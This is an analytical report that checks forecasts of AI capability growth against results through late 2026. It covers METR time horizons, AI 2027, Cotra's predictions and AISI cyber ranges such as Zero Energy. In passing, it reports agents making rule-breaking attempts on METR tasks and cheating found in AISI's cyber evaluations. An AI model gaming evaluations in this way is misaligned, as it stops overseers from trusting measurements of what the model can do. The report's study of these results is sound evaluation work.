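These forecasts are hard to check because they concern an average of graded scores, but METR now includes RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon suite, where each attempt either passes or fails. An agent that scored 0.7 on every task would average 0.7, but it would pass none of them if the pass mark were 1.

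Agents seem to have improved quickly around the forecast date. On four of the seven tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts on average. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%. If METR's pass mark is close to the expert level, the best agents probably exceeded 0.73 by February 2026, and they may have matched the experts well before December. But the newer model may have gained most on these four tasks.

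### METR's trend after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before. Its 50% time horizon is 60 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The table projects that figure forward to the release dates of three later models, using three doubling times. The longest, 207 days, is just under the seven months in the 2025 paper. METR estimated the other two in January 2026.

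| Model | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 8.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 14.8 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–66) |

The long-run trend gives a horizon below the measured interval for all three models. At that rate, agents would have reached a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, 13 months later than they did. Both faster trends give horizons inside the intervals, but METR had already used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate those trends. So only Claude Opus 4.6 really tests them, and its measured horizon lies between their predictions.

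The 2025 paper had noted, based on only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives 4.8 to 13.8 hours for February 2026, which includes the measured 12. This forecast was more accurate than the one from the paper's headline figure, which was based on a longer period.

### How rough is this check?

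The estimated time horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of 97 days between the two releases. The doubling time would be 144 days if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, and 57 days if it were 66 hours, the top. All three are faster than the long-run trend. A doubling time as slow as 218 days would require Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to be at the top of its interval, 106 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's to be at the bottom. That is unlikely, because both models attempted largely the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard set would tend to move both horizons in the same direction.

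The estimated doubling time also depends on the task suite. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of 126 days on the original suite and 89 days on the new one, both well below 207 days. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so neither figure is clearly wrong.

Lee argues that the apparent acceleration in the months before April 2026 could be a statistical artifact. The caution is fair for Claude Opus 4.6's jump over GPT-5.2, because the measurement depends on very few long tasks. It is less convincing for the whole year, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also above the long-run trend, and their horizons were easier to measure.

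### The same trend at 80% success

At the 80% success threshold, forecasts from the long-run trend were at first too high. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Doubling every 207 days would have brought the best horizon to 37 minutes by the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but METR measured 27 minutes.

In August 2025, tdo pointed out in a discussion thread, *tdko's Shortform*, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. A commenter compared this with a faster-than-exponential curve from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. That curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model that year would have a horizon eight times as long.

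No model did in 2025. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay critical of such forecasts, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. Extrapolating the long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about one hour for that date.

Part of this jump came from METR's March 2026 correction rather than from progress. The correction removed an error that had generally made 80% horizons too short, and the earlier figures in this comparison still contain that error. Even so, the *AI 2027* curve was off by a factor of nine in November, and results roughly matched it a few months later. Neither a few months of results nor one strong model is a good basis for judging the curve.

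### The results of June and November 2026

A 60-minute time horizon in February 2025 would have grown by late June 2026 to about 5 hours at the long-run rate, 13 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 44 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Using its standard method, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. This is closest to the 13-hour prediction, though the long-run prediction is at the lower edge of the interval. Leaving out the attempts that broke the rules raises the estimate to 71 hours, which is above all three predictions, so the trend that fits best depends on how METR scores those attempts.

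By 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newer results, the three rates gave predictions of 8, 29 and 139 hours. Differences this large should be easier to detect, even with noisy measurements. But the newer results come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the predictions.

Newsroom America reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, but this doesn't show which of the three doubling times was right. The 2025 forecasts also didn't cover the tasks in the update that require judgement. The models did worse than people on one of these tasks, scoring philosophical arguments.

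*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports Todd's estimate that the most powerful available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this refers to 50% success, as seems likely, it is close to the 29 hours implied by a doubling time of 131 days. However, Todd inferred the estimate from Anthropic's capability index rather than measuring the models on long tasks, so its accuracy depends on the assumed relation between that index and task length.

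### A median of 24 hours

Some forecasters adjust the trend by judgement. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast Ajeya Cotra made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

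This adjustment gave little weight to the faster trend. Starting from a time horizon of five hours at Claude Opus 4.5's release, doubling every 131 days would give 42 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 89 days would give 114 hours. Both figures are above Cotra's 80th percentile. METR published those doubling times two weeks after Cotra made the forecast.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was one doubling short of Cotra's median, with more than ten months to go. Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and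 four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise descriptions. The results had flaws, but a person working alone would need weeks or months for such a project.

Another of Cotra's reasons is that longer tasks, such as month-long projects, are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes years of work almost always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a longer project while others did the pieces, and the measured horizon could then grow very fast. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

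By late November 2026, the retraction no longer looked clearly better than the original forecast. Todd's 30 to 40 hours is within Cotra's original range and far below 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring is below both. The 71-hour estimate, which excludes the rule-breaking attempts, is above the original range but below the revised guess. There may never be a measurement good enough to decide between the two forecasts. Cotra had anticipated this, writing that METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure agents' horizons through the end of the year.

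In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would do all AI research, with no need for people. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Claude Opus 4.6 came out she thought it was about right. METR's study of Anthropic, which ended in late October, found that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. AI is therefore very unlikely to be doing all AI research by the end of the year, now only weeks away, but if it isn't, that will be only weak evidence against a 10% forecast.

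### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% at publication to 85% by the end of August 2025, according to a commenter in tdo's thread. The best score that month was 75%, so agents made about half of the predicted gain. No agent passed 85% until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026, seven months later than predicted.

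The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, and estimated that progress on the quantitative ones had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, nine months of progress in the scenario would take about 14 months.

A few months later, the group concluded in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that its more recent forecasts had been too slow, because coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. The group had estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all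 its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

New measurements explain only part of that change. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his new doubling time. Results on METR's tasks, which can show how fast horizons are growing, can't establish what horizon a company would need before it could do without its engineers.

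In August, the group acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, three doublings take the extra speed from 0.5 to 4, making engineers five times as fast. This measure is closer to the event they want to forecast, but companies' estimates of uplift are much less reliable than benchmark scores.

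In November, METR's study of Anthropic led to a larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot.

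Progress in task length, however, was far behind the scenario. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in the scenario's fast version, agents could complete tasks by late 2026 that take people months. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about a working week. If both comparisons are right, AI at this level of ability sped up research more than the scenario forecast. Alternatively, METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high.

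### Did the errors run one way?

The forecasts of top benchmark scores were too high, while the main forecast of an uncapped measure, METR's 50% horizon, was too low. Differences between the measures explain some of this. The logistic curves for SWE-bench Verified assumed that agents could approach 100%, but faulty tests held scores back for a time. METR's long-run trend averaged in years before reasoning models, so it was too slow once developers began training models to reason. The forecast for simple scaffolds was too low for a similar reason, as its data came almost entirely from models without that training.

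It is harder to judge the intervals. Agents reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified within the predicted interval, but it was almost two years wide. The interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench runs until 2033. Kwa and colleagues calculated that agents would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That could still prove correct, but if the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, agents will reach that length around June 2027, before the interval begins.

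One successful interval is weak evidence that a forecasting method is reliable. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain the result only 70% of the time will still usually pass a single test. These forecasts also aren't independent, since they all cover roughly the same two years and the same change in how developers train models. A similar set of forecasts made just before a slowdown could have erred in the opposite direction.

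| Forecast | Made | Method | Prediction | Interval | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | February 2025 | Two-step | 87% by January 2026 | Not given | 80.9%, so too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | February 2025 | Two-step | 54% by January 2026 | Not given | About 74%, so too low |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | February 2025 | Two-step | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 (95%) | April 2026, inside the interval |
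| RE-Bench score | February 2025 | Two-step | 0.73 by January 2026 | Not given | No comparable score, but probably exceeded by February 2026 |
| RE-Bench expert level | February 2025 | Two-step | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 (95%) | Possibly reached early |
| METR's 50% horizon | March 2025 | Long-run exponential | 3.2 hours for February 2026 | Not given | About 12 hours, so too low |
| One-month 50% horizon | March 2025 | Long-run exponential | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Same range | Open, may come early |
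| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Scenario | 85% by end of August 2025 | Not given | 75%, so too high |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | April 2025 | Faster-than-exponential curve | 4 hours by end of 2025 | Not given | 27 minutes in November 2025, 4 hours in early 2026 |
| Cotra, 50% horizon | January 2026 | Trend adjusted by judgement | 24 hours by end of 2026 | 15 to 40 hours (60%) | Open, indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours |
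| Cotra, revised | February 2026 | Judgement | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Not given | Open, same indirect estimate |

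## Did trend forecasts for cyber agents come true?

Cyber agents improved faster than the trend forecasts implied. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues estimated that the best agents would solve 90% of the Cybench security tasks around December 2026, and agents reached that level eight to ten months earlier. In April 2026, two new models also performed well above the trends AISI had fitted to its own cyber tests.

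### Cybench

The forecasts for January 2026 were 55% for agents with a simple scaffold and 66% for the best agents. Both forecasts used the two-step method, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating.

Agents reached the lower figure early. TakeoverBench, a website that reproduces Cybench's public leaderboard, lists OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) at 23%, Claude Opus 4 (May) at 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September) at 55%. By this comparison, simple agents were three to four months ahead of the forecast, but the comparison is loose because the leaderboard uses a different scaffold from the one the researchers used.

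The best agents beat their forecast by more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 89% of the tasks on average in the company's own tests. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its test infrastructure, but even if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 78% on the full set, 12 points above the forecast. On the logit scale, the forecast implied a rise of 2.0 from 20%, the best score with the researchers' own scaffold. The actual rise was between 2.7 and 3.5, which is 1.3 to 1.7 times the forecast rise.

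It is less clear which model first passed 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February 2026, but accounts differ on what that score measures. According to the website AI World, it was the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 30 attempts, but a later comparison by Anthropic gives 100% as the average success rate of single attempts. By both accounts, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 100% in April, again on 35 tasks.

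Pimpale and colleagues gave a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for when agents would reach 90% on Cybench. Agents reached 90% either two months before the interval began or in its first month. By then, Anthropic had stopped treating Cybench as a useful measure of progress.

### Why the Cybench forecast was slow

The forecast for the best agents was based on the highest public scores, but few people had yet tried hard to get high scores on Cybench. As a result, the Cybench forecast for the best agents was only 11 points above the one for simple agents, compared with 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, and included little of the improvement that better scaffolds and larger budgets would bring.

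That can't be the whole explanation, because simple agents also improved faster than forecast. On the public leaderboard, the best score rose from 23% at the end of January 2025 to 55% eight months later, a rise that was forecast to take about eleven months.

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench used the same line from release date to Elo rating. If the only error had been underestimating the growth of general ability, the best agents should have beaten both forecasts, but they fell about six points short on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests lowered scores on that benchmark, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the conversion of Elo ratings into scores, because the Cybench curve was fitted mostly to data from its flat lower end.

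Some of the rise may also come from leaked answers, because the tasks and many solutions have been public since 2024. Nobody has published an estimate of how many points this may have added.

### AISI's two trends and the models that broke them

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. In February 2026, it lowered its estimate for the 80% threshold to 4.7 months.

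The fit included so few models that one unusual result could have produced the faster rate. AISI therefore repeated the calculation, leaving out a different model each time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on any single model. But this check can't detect an error that affects all the newest models' results. For example, if AISI's six longest tasks happen to suit AI models, every version of the fit includes that error.

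The two rates soon give different forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By early April 2026, the horizon would grow to about 27 minutes at the slower rate and 40 minutes at the faster one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best cyber models of its time, so both forecasts are probably somewhat low for the best model.

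Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April and substantially exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's chart, where the estimates for the two models spread over a wide range.

The range is wide because the models rarely failed long tasks. AISI calculates the range by resampling its tasks and attempts 1,000 times, much as METR does. Claude Mythos Preview never failed any of the six longest tasks, so the resamples contain no failures that would locate where its success rate begins to fall, and a curve that predicts high success even on tasks that take days fits well. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at only one of the six, and about a third of resamples leave that task out. Even those failures were due to AISI's token limit, since the model solved the task every time without it.

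The lower end of such an estimate is more useful to a forecaster than the upper end. Even if the best model's true 80% horizon in April was only two hours, it had doubled almost three times from 16 minutes, or about once every two months.

It would be unfair to count the April results as a failed forecast by AISI, which never offered either trend as a prediction and says the evidence can't show how the pace will change or when models will reach a given level. But anyone who had used the February fit as a forecast would have been badly wrong within two months, even though the fit had passed its own check.

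Claude Mythos Preview changed the software trend much less. When AISI added it to METR's results, the doubling time of the 80% horizon fell from 4.2 months to 4. The jump may have been larger in security than in software generally, but one new model can't move a trend line fitted to many older ones very far, so the doubling time could change this little even if the jump in software was sizeable.

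### A cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks

A jump in scores on one set of tasks might come from the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reduces this risk by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score per model, using a modified version of Epoch's capability index. The benchmarks include Cybench, AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, and private tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic.

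These benchmarks score models in different ways. On CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known weakness in a program and has to write input that crashes the program. ExploitBench uses 41 weaknesses in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers, and gives partial credit for up to 16 abilities an attacker could gain. Most of the benchmarks report the average success rate of single attempts, but some count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds.

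Epoch AI converts all the results to percentages and tries to allow for impossible tasks. In each ExploitGym task, for instance, a model must exploit one of 898 weaknesses to run its own code on a target. The benchmark's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses can be exploited this way, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. It found that any maximum from 50% upwards gives similar results.

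The best models' scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the earlier trend, a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Neither model's interval includes zero, so both were probably ahead of the trend, but how far ahead is uncertain.

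Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were about equally good. Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. The later ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show it.

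The index only partly supports AISI's finding, because it includes AISI's own tests. The cyber ranges were among the four benchmarks that contributed most to the jump, along with ExploitBench, ExploitGym and an Anthropic benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The index also mostly measures how well models exploit weaknesses that someone has already found. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so the seven-month lead doesn't apply to that skill.

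### Steps through a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges are a separate check on the pace of progress. There were originally two. *The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and *Cooling Tower* is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

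A straight line through the two averages for The Last Ones rises by 0.45 steps a month and reaches 32 steps in early 2030. If the larger budget had raised both averages by the full 59%, the line would reach 32 steps around the start of 2028. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Completing the range once is easier than averaging 32 steps, but the forecast would still have been far too late.

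| Range | Design | Best run by February 2026 | First reported completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | 22 steps | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | 3 steps | May 2026, newer version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, no planted route | Not yet in use | December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

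The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance.

*How good is Mythos?* argues that the first full completion doesn't imply a large jump, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close. AISI's figures up to February only partly support this. The best run had covered 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that an expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack, so the later steps were evidently much harder. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours, so the human times are rough too.

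Counting only completed runs can exaggerate progress, because on a 32-step attack a small gain in reliability per step can raise the number of completed runs from almost none to many. The average number of steps completed is a better sign that a first completed run is near.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

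On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June, failed every time.

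The agents started with a computer on the network but no login. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

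AISI's prediction was wrong, but the range was also easier than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well with the simulation. The range's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for attacks, and the models ran without their usual misuse safeguards. A correctly configured range might have stayed unbeaten for longer, though the router mistake can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed if it started from the same position.

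Unlike the Cybench forecast, the failed prediction was a judgement AISI made knowing the range and the April results. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI's experts had just watched two models exceed their trends, but they still underestimated the next ones.

### A single jump or a faster trend?

In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether the April results were an isolated break or the start of faster growth. After an isolated break, progress should have returned to roughly its old pace, and the first evidence suggested that it had. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Claude Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks, compared with 29.2% for the earlier model. On another Anthropic test, it found weaknesses that crashed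 programs 80% of the time, up from 76.7%.

The autumn results, however, suggest that progress was faster than the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, solved it every time. On a success curve with a slope β of 1, going from 10% to 90% success requires an 81-fold increase in the time horizon, or 6.3 doublings. That would take about 30 months at AISI's February rate, but OpenAI's models took about three months.

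That calculation probably greatly overstates the change. The curve is an average over many tasks, some easy for the model and some hard. On a single task, models tend to fail nearly always or succeed nearly always, so learning one missing technique could turn a zero into a perfect score. Zero Energy is a single task with no published human completion time, so it can't be placed on AISI's trend line. AISI also hasn't reported a result for any Claude model on it, so we can't tell from this task whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Mythos Preview.

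The two Astra models have similar success rates, so cost and speed are more useful for comparing them. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months later, and its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, making the same attack about 2.6 times cheaper. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Lower costs matter to an attacker even when the chance of success stays the same. However, two models aren't enough to fit a trend.

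Together with the April results, this makes an isolated jump less likely than it seemed in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration since April will slow down. That doesn't establish a rate, and as of 25 November AISI had published no doubling time to replace the one from February. It had also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a new estimate would depend partly on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

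Forecasters can also use the delay between closed and open-weight models, which doesn't require a new doubling time. AISI found that the delay was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, used a delay of 4 to 6 months to forecast that open-weight models will match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

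This forecast assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce a jump as quickly as they reproduced steady progress. AISI warned in July that its results didn't show whether they could match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that quickly. With a delay of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI had announced no such model by 25 November, but it doesn't publish tests of every open-weight release.

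## What do trends on test tasks say about real work?

Agents might pass month-long tests and still be unable to do a programmer's job. To predict when they could do the job from trends on the tests, a forecaster has to estimate how much harder the job is. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the time-horizon trend, said the best agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. It called the measure helpful but said it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact".

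Critics claim that agents are worse at real work than at tests, and that they are also improving more slowly at real work. These two claims are easy to confuse. Worse performance alone delays a forecast by a fixed amount, about 22 months if the horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than for tests and also doubles every 131 days. If improvement is slower too, the delay keeps growing.

### How test tasks differ from a job

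Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

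In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the usual 50% success threshold because he sees reliability as the main problem with AI systems. He also notes that a software engineer may oversee projects that take months or years, whereas METR's tasks take a day or two at most.

All of this suggests that agents will do worse at real work than on test tasks, but it doesn't necessarily mean they will improve at it more slowly. The strongest argument for slower improvement is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it may raise test scores faster than it improves performance on the rest of the job.

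### The extra step in *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate the size of the gap between test tasks and real work in *Timelines Forecast*, the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could then run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

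Their first method extends METR's trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about six months on real work, as timed by the best people with strong incentives. He thought it would need about ten years on tasks like METR's, 20 times as long, to allow for the gap between tests and real work. Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks on the tests would be enough.

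The table shows how these choices change the date. The calculations use 2,000 working hours a year and start in March 2025. They leave out any speed-up of research by AI and the model's smaller adjustments, such as four months for making agents cheap and fast enough. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Steady doubling | Shrinking doubling time |
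|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Jurkovic, tests) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 6 months (Lifland, real work) | 12.0 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland, tests) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% interval) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

The factor of 20 delays the superhuman coder by 19 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only five if it shrinks. On the shrinking curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so even raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 adds only four months. Lifland gave this kind of curve a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. A forecaster who believes in it hardly needs to consider how much harder real work is, so the choice of curve matters more than the allowance for that difficulty.

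### Adding up the gaps

The second method starts from the date when agents reach a very high score on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research benchmark. It then adds the time needed to acquire each ability that the benchmark doesn't test. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

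| What agents still have to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
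| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The outside forecasters expected agents to master month-long projects sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but they expected nearly every other step to take much longer, especially working from vague instructions without tests. There was little evidence to settle the disagreement. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimate for that last step on how much worse agents did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best one. They say they estimated most of these steps much less rigorously than the growth of the time horizon.

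### Corrections and criticism

In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland responded to feedback by moving his median from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. In December, the team reported a bug in how the program estimated how much AI speeds up research between the start and the end. In one example, AI speeds up progress 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end. The speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87-fold, but the program calculated 3.06-fold. The bug had moved the median by about nine months. The team also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which it considers unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

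The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, so it no longer has to guess a required horizon. METR's study of Anthropic prompted the group to revise its forecast in November 2026, when it judged a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Two weeks after METR's study came out, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data from inside AI companies contradict such forecasts. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks agents can do by a factor of more than 100, though he grants that its authors warned of a large gap.

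### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on its researchers' own tasks, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. From the published data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google DeepMind and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data alone would give because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

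He compares these figures with estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies test horizons of about six and nine hours, respectively.

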